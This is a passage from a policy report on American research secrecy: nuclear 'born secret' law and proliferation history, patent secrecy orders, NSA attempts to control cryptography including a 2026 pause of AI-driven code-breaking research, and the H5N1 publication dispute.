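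These proposals would have freed the power industry, but only the three-year limit might have helped Morland, whose article was about weapons. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams, who had worked for *The New York Times* on the Pentagon Papers, addressed the issue more directly when he testified to the House subcommittee in 1980. He wanted Congress to exclude anything the public already knew, whether or not officials had declassified it. He also thought the government should have to meet Stewart's test by proving that the harm would "surely" follow. The magazine's lawyers conceded that Congress had a "legitimate need to protect certain information dealing with atomic weapons", but they objected to how much else the Act covered.

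The Department of Energy told the subcommittee that any major overhaul was unnecessary and "could be counterproductive". Yet it asked *The Progressive* to withhold much less than the Act lets it restrict. It objected only to technical passages that, it said, had no accurate public equivalent. A law limited to undisclosed details of weapon design would have covered that objection. Such a law would also fit Volokh's exception for extraordinarily serious harms and meet most of Abrams's objections to what the Act covers.

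The Department of Energy's Part 1045 rules on private information already lean this way, but the department could change them. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to uphold an overbroad law merely because the government promised to use it sparingly.

The two sides would still disagree about proof. Abrams would require near certainty of harm before an injunction, while Warren accepted much less. Oakes thought Warren should not have granted the injunction on written statements alone, so he would presumably have wanted witnesses the defence could question. The courts would have to settle this even if the law covered only design details.

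Congress has already written one law that avoids much of the problem. A U.S. Department of Justice study of bomb-making instructions found that anyone could easily get them from legitimate reference books and similar sources. Congress responded in 1999 with a law that did not ban the instructions but made it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction while intending that the knowledge be used for a violent federal crime, or knowing that the particular recipient plans to use it for one. This law resembles the one in *Humanitarian Law Project* because it depends on the speaker's relationship to a dangerous listener. It would almost certainly survive a First Amendment challenge, but it would not have applied to *The Progressive*, whose editors had no such intent and no particular reader in mind.

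## Did the secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (Europe Sun, *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*, 2026, citing the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). There is no public evidence that any terrorist group has a bomb. Mark and Scher take these facts as a sign that born secrecy may have had some indirect success.

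Factors other than secrecy could explain the same facts. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country that wants to make either must build large plants that other governments can detect, attack or refuse to supply. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Many have never wanted the weapons. Japan, Germany and Canada have had nuclear industries and excellent physicists for decades, and secrecy cannot explain why a country that could build a bomb has chosen not to. Wellerstein largely favours these explanations over secrecy. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he said that access to written information did not usually determine whether nuclear programmes succeeded or failed.

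The claim that "secrecy worked" also combines two kinds of secrecy. One is the government's control over its own files and employees, which most countries with nuclear weapons practise. The other is the born-secret rule, which extends that control to private people. Almost all the historical evidence concerns the first kind.

### Three physicists without secrets

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two later left. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, they communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody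 could give them hints through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. It ended in the spring of 1967 with a design that Livermore's experts judged would have worked.

The physicists in the experiment received security clearances because any weapon design they produced would be secret under the born-secret rule, even though they had used no secrets to produce it. When the Energy Department later released the reports, its reviewers blacked out the list of published works the physicists had consulted.

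The result suggests that secrecy about the design of a basic atomic bomb would delay a capable team by about three years. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American doctorates in their field. They could also use the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the beginning that a bomb was possible. Most governments that want a bomb could find people like them, but a terrorist group might not. Robert Selden, one of the three, said decades later that a group could do it if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

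The participants in the experiment also built nothing. Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the nuclear material and assembling the device without dying. In the experiment's cost estimate, producing that material was the major expense.

### How long other countries took

Later programmes did not go faster as more information became public, although they should have if a shortage of information had been the main obstacle. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie gives approximate dates for nine programmes in a chapter based on his work with Graham Spinardi. The "Years taken" column gives the difference between the two dates before it.

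| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test or weapon | Years taken | First thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 |
| Israel | about 1957, uncertain | about 1968, uncertain | about 11 | unknown |
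| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | none by the mid-1990s |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | none |
| Pakistan | about 1974, uncertain | unknown | unknown | none by the mid-1990s |

Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, after MacKenzie's chronology ends. South Africa dismantled its weapons in the early 1990s.

Every programme after the first appears to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, although each started with the knowledge that a bomb would work. Information may still have mattered, since later programmes usually had less money and urgency than the wartime United States, and some had to hide. But it is hard to see evidence in these dates that the gradual release of secret information made later bombs possible.

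The most useful information was that a bomb could be built at all, and the United States revealed that at Hiroshima. MacKenzie argues that the news, together with fear of the West, turned a modest Soviet research effort into a top priority. Britain's 1952 test similarly persuaded the French that a country smaller than a superpower could succeed. The official American history, published in August 1945, disclosed which materials had worked, so the Soviet Union could concentrate on one of them.

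### Spies and salesmen

Espionage offers a more direct test, because spies gave some countries the secrets that the law was supposed to protect. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. The Soviet designers decided to copy it, but they still needed four years, even though Stalin gave the project top priority. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. He later said the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

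Khariton had an interest in playing down the help he got from a spy. In Wellerstein's more moderate account, the Soviet team used the spy's information to coordinate its research and check its results. Fuchs probably saved the team some time, but nobody can say how much, since the Soviets also had to create an entire industry to produce the material for the bomb.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which gave Britain an even better source than stolen papers. The 1946 Act ended the collaboration, and the following year Britain decided to build its own copy of the bomb, which took five years. Former members of the Los Alamos team wrote a manual from memory, but they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and the project had to redo many experiments whose results they had left behind. Other British agencies caused part of the delay by refusing to release skilled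 staff. Still, Britain, an ally, is one of the clearest cases in which the Act's secrecy made another country's programme harder.

Pakistan's bomb program benefited from both theft and gifts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked at the European enrichment company URENCO, took his knowledge of enrichment home. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this gift barely sped up the Pakistani bomb. American officials told reporters that Pakistan needed several years to master the design, and one compared it to a recipe that does not guarantee a good cake on the first try.

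Khan's network then promised to sell Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Libya gave up its weapons project in 2003.

Khan's career complicates both explanations. He showed that blueprints alone are not enough. Yet the secrets he took from URENCO were about producing bomb material, so control of material depended partly on secrecy. The American born-secret rule could not have stopped him, though, because he took the information from a European company.

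### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The main explanation for these delays comes from research on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They studied the history of the first bomb, interviewed American weapons designers, and compared the programmes of other countries.

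Los Alamos is part of their evidence. Some physicists expected the bomb to be easy to build once they had the fissile material, and in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought about six theorists could solve the design problems. Less than three years after the first plans, the technical staff had grown to around 3,000, because the hardest problems were in engineering.

The laboratory at Livermore is an unusually good comparison because, when it opened in 1952, its designers could read the written results from Los Alamos and use the American stock of bomb material. Their first two tests still failed, and one left the test tower standing. Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy what Los Alamos had done, so the failures are better evidence of how hard it is to design something new than of how hard it is to copy. But access to all the written secrets clearly did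 not make anyone an expert. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty.

The designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi insisted that computer models could not replace human judgement. Many had a motive to say so, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the need for tests to keep a skill alive is an argument against a ban. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. A more serious limit of the interviews is that almost all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones leave more room for error. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two researchers conceded that nothing they found ruled out a crude device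 put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

Buying equipment can also replace some skills, but it was not enough for Iraq. From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, yet by 1991 it had neither a finished design nor enough material for one bomb. MacKenzie attributes much of this failure to a shortage of skilled people, but Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route to bomb material.

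Countries can train skilled people, often legally. Carrigan (2007) found in *Learning to build the bomb* that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreign weapons experts. They sent their own scientists to train abroad, often at civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne in the United States, and at least one of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. So the American government kept documents secret while teaching foreigners skills that could be at least as valuable as the documents.

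Tacit knowledge weakens the case for secrecy because it limits how much hiding plans can slow a country down. If a full set of plans saves a country only part of the work of building a bomb, hiding them can delay it only by the time that part takes. The rest of the delay comes from the difficulty of the work and would exist without any law.

### After the hydrogen bomb article

The hydrogen bomb may be an exception. MacKenzie found that designers had more confidence in written knowledge for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb, and three of the four countries that followed the United States went from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. Secrecy can protect knowledge that people can write down, so if Judge Warren's injunction against *The Progressive* could have delayed anyone, it would have been in building a hydrogen bomb.

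France took eight years to get from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, the longest gap in the table, while China took only three. Secrecy may have delayed France, but the dates do not show whether it lacked the idea, the money or the material. All five countries had built hydrogen bombs before 1979, so the article could have helped only a sixth country.

Two more countries have announced thermonuclear tests since the article was published: India nineteen years later, in 1998, and North Korea thirty-eight years later, in 2017. Many outside experts doubted India's claim. Nobody has shown that either country used the article, and far better information was available by then. MacKenzie reports that by the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book discussed hydrogen bomb design in detail. The lawsuit helped make such information available by turning collecting and publishing it into a libertarian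 cause.

DeVolpi and colleagues had judged from the draft that a country starting with Morland's article would still need to spend billions of dollars on development, which only a large, technologically advanced nation could afford. Warren himself had written that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement. Nothing since has contradicted them, but that is weak evidence that the article did no harm, because a weapons programme that learned something useful from it would have no reason to say so.

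### What the secrecy cost

Quist wrote his study of classification mainly for the Energy Department and accepts that governments need secrets, but he also describes the costs of secrecy. He argues that scientists who cannot read one another's results duplicate work, miss errors, and lose the chance to find uses for a discovery in another field. He cites the American lead in microwave electronics and computers as an example of the benefits of openness. That lead reportedly grew after a 1946 decision to release wartime research.

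Secrecy may even have delayed the first bomb. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of the 1941 British report that judged an atomic bomb feasible. Gregory Breit, who had organised the physicists' self-censorship, was secretive about related research. Quist thinks the two men's caution probably set the American effort back significantly.

The harm to civilian technology is harder to measure. The Commission's restrictions on the centrifuge companies and KMS Fusion must have discouraged some research, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much. Companies also sometimes profited from secrecy, as the owners of SILEX probably did.

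The harm secrecy did to public debate is better documented than its effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and some of them hoped that American restraint would set an example. The public could not read their report until 1974. Quist writes that unnecessary secrecy about fallout from weapons tests probably did much to destroy the Commission's credibility.

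Wellerstein thinks that secrecy also helped the American stockpile grow so large, since few people knew its size and many assumed they could not discuss it. He explains how reasonable officials can create an excessive system of secrecy. Releasing one technical fact rarely brings much benefit, and an official can always imagine it helping a terrorist, so keeping it secret for another year always seems sensible. After decades of such decisions, the government has an enormous number of secrets, most of them probably unimportant, and the whole subject seems closed to outsiders.

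### Why the question is hard to settle

Measuring the effect of secrecy would require comparing the world with a similar one in which the United States had published everything. Physics World describes Wellerstein's book as exploring what might have happened if nuclear secrecy had ended with the first bombings. Open publication would have changed politics as well as physics research, and might have led to an agreement on international control of nuclear materials or to a faster arms race.

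The historical record doesn't clearly show whether secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Apart from Livermore, every programme in MacKenzie's study had to produce its fissile material while designing its weapon, so he warns against concluding that design takes any particular number of months or years. There are few countries to compare, and they differed in wealth, urgency and outside help. Most of the nuclear powers also kept their own secrets, so American secrecy was never the only barrier.

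Secrecy's successes would also be hard to detect. A government that considered a bomb in 1960 but dropped the idea because the published literature was too thin might have left only a single memo in a closed archive. Neither critics nor defenders of secrecy can therefore show how often this happened, if at all. Wellerstein accepts that the best argument for secrecy, that it adds time or expense and gives diplomats longer to act, is reasonable, although the evidence for it is hard to establish.

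The born-secret rule's contribution is even harder to find. Fuchs was an insider who passed on the bomb's description before the Act existed, and ordinary espionage law could deal with people like him. The rule could have slowed the spread only by stopping an outsider within reach of American law from publishing something that a foreign programme lacked. The most plausible cases are the centrifuge companies, SILEX and the inventors under secrecy orders. Several involved new methods of producing bomb material, the hardest obstacle for a country trying to build a bomb, so a leak could have helped a foreign programme. Morland's article is a much weaker case.

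### Delay behind a chokepoint

The evidence suggests that secrecy can slow a weapons programme, but how much it delays the bomb depends on how the country gets its fissile material. Suppose a country needs three years to design a bomb and six years to build the plants and produce the material. If it starts both jobs at once, the design will be ready three years before the material, so secrecy that adds two years to the design work would not delay the bomb. If the country instead stole or bought the material, the same secrecy would delay the bomb by two years.

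This model leaves out that designers need to experiment with real material and that secrecy about producing that material can lengthen the six years. But it explains why secrecy about bomb design could be nearly useless against a state that has to make its own material, yet still useful against a group that has stolen some. It also shows why secrecy about enrichment probably matters more than secrecy about design.

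Delaying a nuclear weapons programme is useful mainly if other governments can act in the meantime. The large plants that make fissile material give inspectors and spies something to find, and the years a country needs to build them give other governments time to apply sanctions, offer security guarantees or attack. Even South Africa's small covert programme was well known to American intelligence. Secrecy adds to the delay that the need for fissile material already imposes.

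The collapse of the Soviet Union left tons of nuclear material poorly guarded and thousands of weapons scientists unemployed. Experts did not leave for hostile states as expected, and no terrorist group built a nuclear bomb. This may be because the United States helped to secure the material, because few groups tried to build a bomb, or because building one took more skill than officials had thought. Control of material is the best-supported explanation for the small number of nuclear states, but not a complete one.

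This argument depends on the gap between knowing how to make a bomb and having one. Wellerstein contrasts nuclear weapons with computer viruses, for which the written code is the finished technology. Someone who copies a virus needs no industrial plant or rare metal, so secrecy would have to be the only barrier. How far the nuclear precedent applies to hazardous AI models depends heavily on whether they have a chokepoint of their own.

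## Has the rule been extended to other sciences, such as cryptography and biology?

Congress has not written a born-secret rule for cryptography or biology. Someone who learns how to break a code needs little more than computers to use the knowledge, so if secrecy is most useful where there is no other barrier, cryptography was the obvious candidate for a second born-secret law. In 1978 the director of the National Security Agency asked for powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress never granted them. In both fields, the government has relied on patents, research grants, export rules and requests.

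### Secrecy orders on patents

The broadest American law on private inventions is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies to every field of technology and held up Keith Brueckner's fusion patent. The Patent Office shows the defence agencies applications that might affect national security. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must impose a secrecy order. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison.

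The House Committee on Government Operations examined this system in 1980 and found almost no checks on it. The Patent Office could question a request for secrecy but could not refuse it. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and had denied ten of them.

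Congress also never decided how long such secrecy should last in peacetime. The 1951 Act let orders continue without review until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had declared during the Korean War. The emergency lasted 25 years longer than the war, so orders could continue without review until March 1979. One order covered a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles made by Conductron, a Michigan company. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, when it faced a bill of about $650,000 for destroying secret scrap, but the order lasted until 1975.

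The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 3,435 in the middle of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then fell to 4,109 by the start of 1978. By the early 2020s it was above 6,000 again, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists.

This is still very different from a born-secret rule, because an invention becomes secret only when an official acts, and the Act affects only people who apply for a patent. A researcher does not need permission under this law to describe the same invention in a journal.

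### Academics take up code-making

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work in cryptography. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) did this work, intercepting and decoding foreign communications and protecting the government's own. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone may know the key that locks a message but only the recipient has the key that opens it. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a practical system that later protected much of the internet.

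The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn from published cryptography research that their codes were weak and replace them. It also feared that academics might stumble on principles behind American codes and publish them. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's staff replied that they had checked two years earlier and found no such directive for research. One of the visitors said that they "would have to get a law passed".

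That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that scientists who discussed their cryptographic research might break the arms export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, but the letter still frightened people. Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that autumn, because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could more easily defend a tenured professor than a student.

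In April 1978, the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two private inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, whose research the National Science Foundation had funded. After press coverage, the agency withdrew the order because the material had already appeared in the open literature. Its director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers. The other order covered a device for scrambling radio conversations, invented by Carl Nicolai and three partners. Inman's reviewers disagreed about that order, but he personally approved it because he believed the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. The agency lifted it later that year.

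Inman then set up a board of senior staff to approve future requests. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, and six of them covered inventions more than forty years old. The two 1978 cases are therefore better evidence of how easily the Act could catch an outsider than of how often it did.

The NSA could also influence research through funding. In 1980 it offered to fund a part of Adleman's work that the National Science Foundation had declined to fund. Adleman had not applied to the NSA and worried that he would have no recourse if it later classified his results. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

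### Admiral Inman asks for more power

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He pointed out that, apart from the patent and export laws, the government could not classify research done on campuses or in companies. According to *Science*, he wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which could classify the work of any American. In a January 1979 speech he argued that uncontrolled publication of cryptologic information posed "serious dangers" to the country, though he could not explain them without revealing secrets.

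Inman's proposal was narrower than the Atomic Energy Act. Like the Act, it would have applied to private people, but he suggested restricting only a "central core" of critical information. The government would bear the burden of proof and need a judge's approval, and anyone who lost money would receive prompt compensation. A new result would therefore be unrestricted until the government persuaded a court to restrict it, whereas the Act makes the information it covers secret without any official decision.

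The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group to discuss the idea with the NSA. At the group's second meeting, in May 1980, members heard that the NSA wanted to explore a system like the Atomic Energy Act's, preferably a voluntary one. The NSA's lawyer had asked them to accept provisionally that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, because secrecy rules prevented him from proving it. The members voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few of the members knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA.

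A draft that autumn proposed that authors voluntarily send sensitive papers to the agency. If the author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five people with clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. The group's final report in 1981 kept the voluntary review and did not recommend a law. Davida dissented, arguing that no restraint was justified. Some researchers sent in papers, and the agency occasionally requested changes but could not require them.

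The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's review of fission papers in 1940, but it had a weaker basis. Unlike Breit's physicists, who understood why a result was dangerous, the cryptographers had to trust what they were told about the danger by an agency that also benefited when codes were weak.

### What the House committee found

The House committee published its findings in December 1980, while the group was still working. It found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claims to control cryptographic research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. It said the intelligence agencies' efforts to restrict the field raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity". Justice Department lawyers had privately concluded in 1978 that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed prior restraint on private scientists.

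The committee also criticised how the NSA dealt with people who submitted manuscripts, summing up its usual answer as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why." The Atomic Energy Commission had given *Scientific American* much the same answer in 1950, for the same reason.

At the committee's hearings, Davida and David Kahn, a historian of codes, argued that the government could not police ideas in this field. Davida said that theory and application are often almost the same thing in computer science, because people can very quickly turn a published procedure into a working device. Inman conceded that policing ideas would be "extraordinarily difficult" and that a system needed the consent of the people it regulated. But he claimed that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea the academics had produced.

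In 1997 the British government disclosed that mathematicians at its code-breaking agency, GCHQ, had discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. Keeping it secret delayed public discovery by a few years at most, because researchers at Stanford and MIT found it independently. GCHQ seems to have made little use of the idea, while the published version made secure commerce over the internet possible.

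Hellman made a similar national security argument in a 1980 manuscript that the committee quoted. He wrote that weak public codes would preserve some foreign intelligence, but that the United States had the most to lose from them because it was the world's most computerised country. The argument depended on how much intelligence the agency was getting, which outsiders could only guess. It still holds up, though, because so much of ordinary life now depends on encryption.

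The government tried again to control cryptography in the 1990s. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, describes the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device whose keys the government would have held so that it could decode messages when authorised. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration dropped the plan. The government also restricted exports of encryption software until lawsuits by two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, and pressure from industry helped loosen the rules. Even then, no law made privately produced cryptographic research secret.

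### AI companies find weaknesses, 2026

In 2026 AI companies were the outsiders who worried the NSA. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers.

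The companies had told the government about the findings well before the public heard of them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which Axios published on 6 December, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause.

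*NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how the details emerged. The Information reported that OpenAI had held back, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses, and Reuters then added Google to the companies named. Axios said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, but Reuters' two anonymous sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the same months for the two pauses but dates the order to halt to the beginning of December, which cannot be right if the companies stopped because the agency asked them to.

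On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed, and the agency urged a faster move to post-quantum codes. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The announcement was necessary because nobody replaces a code without a reason. But every foreign code-breaker also learned from it that there was something to find, much as the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. When the companies then reassured the public about the post-quantum standards, they also showed rivals several places not to look. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, which limits how much else a rival can infer.

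### Clearances, limits on users and a first look

The pause may turn into something more permanent. Reuters described the NSA's plans on 6 December, in a story that also appears as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency was considering three rules:

- people in the AI industry would need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptographic work;
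- AI companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.

The agency had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Neither Reuters nor Axios cites any statute behind the pause or the proposed rules.

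Existing laws do not fit the proposals well. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear matters. The Invention Secrecy Act covers only patent applications, and a company that wants to keep a discovery secret has no reason to file one. Under ordinary classification, an official could classify the NSA's copy of a company's findings, but it is far from clear that this would bind the company, which produced them with its own money. Export rules can restrict the sharing of unpublished technology with foreigners, even inside the United States, so they might offer a basis for limiting who works on the research. They would be a weaker basis for ordering an American researcher to stop studying a cipher.

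A clearance requirement could solve part of the government's legal problem. People who receive clearances sign secrecy agreements, and the courts have let the government censor people who signed, as in the cases of Victor Marchetti and Frank Snepp. If AI researchers accept clearances voluntarily, the government may never need to prove that it could have censored them without a secrecy agreement.

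The companies also have reasons to cooperate that Howard Morland's editors did not. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the handling of encryption sensible. A company that wants to release its next model would be unwise to ignore a request from the NSA.

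### Is the pause worth its cost?

On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide how code-breaking research proceeds and who sees the results. He called such research a "huge national security issue" and a special case. He was talking about encryption, not AI research in general.

The joint statement is cooperative in tone but defends the research. The two companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and because early discovery gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people attack widely used codes. The companies are thus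 adopting something like the NSA's second proposal on their own.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the restrictions will fail because foreign AI companies can do what American ones are forbidden to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He also doubts the NSA's motives, since the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and outsiders never know which side is making the decision. One reason for this distrust, according to Castro, is that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, including by influencing a federal standard that the standards agency later withdrew.

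The case for the pause depends on how a rival would get the knowledge. Axios reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. If theft is the most likely route, each new discovery in an American laboratory adds to the danger, and a pause makes sense until security improves. If Chinese laboratories would soon find the weaknesses on their own, the pause mostly delays defenders. One Reuters source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

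That 90-day figure measures models' general ability, so it may be a poor guide to cryptography. It also leaves out the computing needed to break a code, which might be enormous. That would be a partial material chokepoint and favour whoever has the largest data centres. But even a lead several times as long would be short compared with the time the world needs to change its codes. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and expertise than most organisations, expect to finish changing the codes in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Secrecy can protect some of those who change their codes quickly, but not messages that an adversary has already recorded.

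Such restrictions would burden foreign researchers heavily. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the work for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work in a way that barred them from reading it. The born-secret rule can likewise bar authors from reading their own work. The restrictions could also push talented people towards laboratories abroad, where the NSA has no authority.

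### Biology's default of openness

American policy treats research in most other sciences as open by default, and Inman had a part in that too. In January 1982, by then deputy director of the CIA, he told a meeting of scientists that reviewers should consider possible harm to the nation before a research project began and again before publication. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel reported later that year that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it from universities.

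In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government needs to control federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, it must classify the work. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report such research if it is unclassified, except where a statute allows.

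This reverses the Atomic Energy Act's default by requiring the government to act if it wants to restrict research. But the directive is a presidential policy that a later president can revoke, its exception for statutes leaves the Atomic Energy Act intact, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work that companies do not ordinarily publish. It would therefore do little to protect the cryptographic findings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

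NSDD-189 applies to all the sciences, but its hardest tests have come in biology. In 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, the editors of several leading journals agreed that they might occasionally have to modify or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises on such research but cannot stop it.

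### The bird flu papers, 2011–2012

In 2011 two research groups with US government funding found that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

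In December 2011 the government released the biosecurity board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended this before. The journals delayed publication, and in January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

The advice was hard to carry out. Public health officials in countries with outbreaks had good reason to see the missing details, but no system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the information. Export rules also treat published research much more leniently than unpublished technical information, so withholding the details from the public made it legally harder to share them with foreign scientists. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual publication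 in full.

In late March the board examined revised manuscripts, which made clearer how dangerous the altered viruses were and how the research could be useful. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and twelve to six for publishing Fouchier's. The government accepted the advice, and both papers appeared in full by June.

Despite this reversal, the original worry may have been reasonable. Six of the eighteen members who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed full publication, and nobody knows whether the papers ever helped someone with bad intentions. But the episode shows how little an adviser can do once the work is finished. Scientists had already discussed the results at conferences, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. To keep such results secret, a government would have had to classify the project before it began, as NSDD-189 envisaged.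 This would have been difficult in Rotterdam, where the American government was only a funder.

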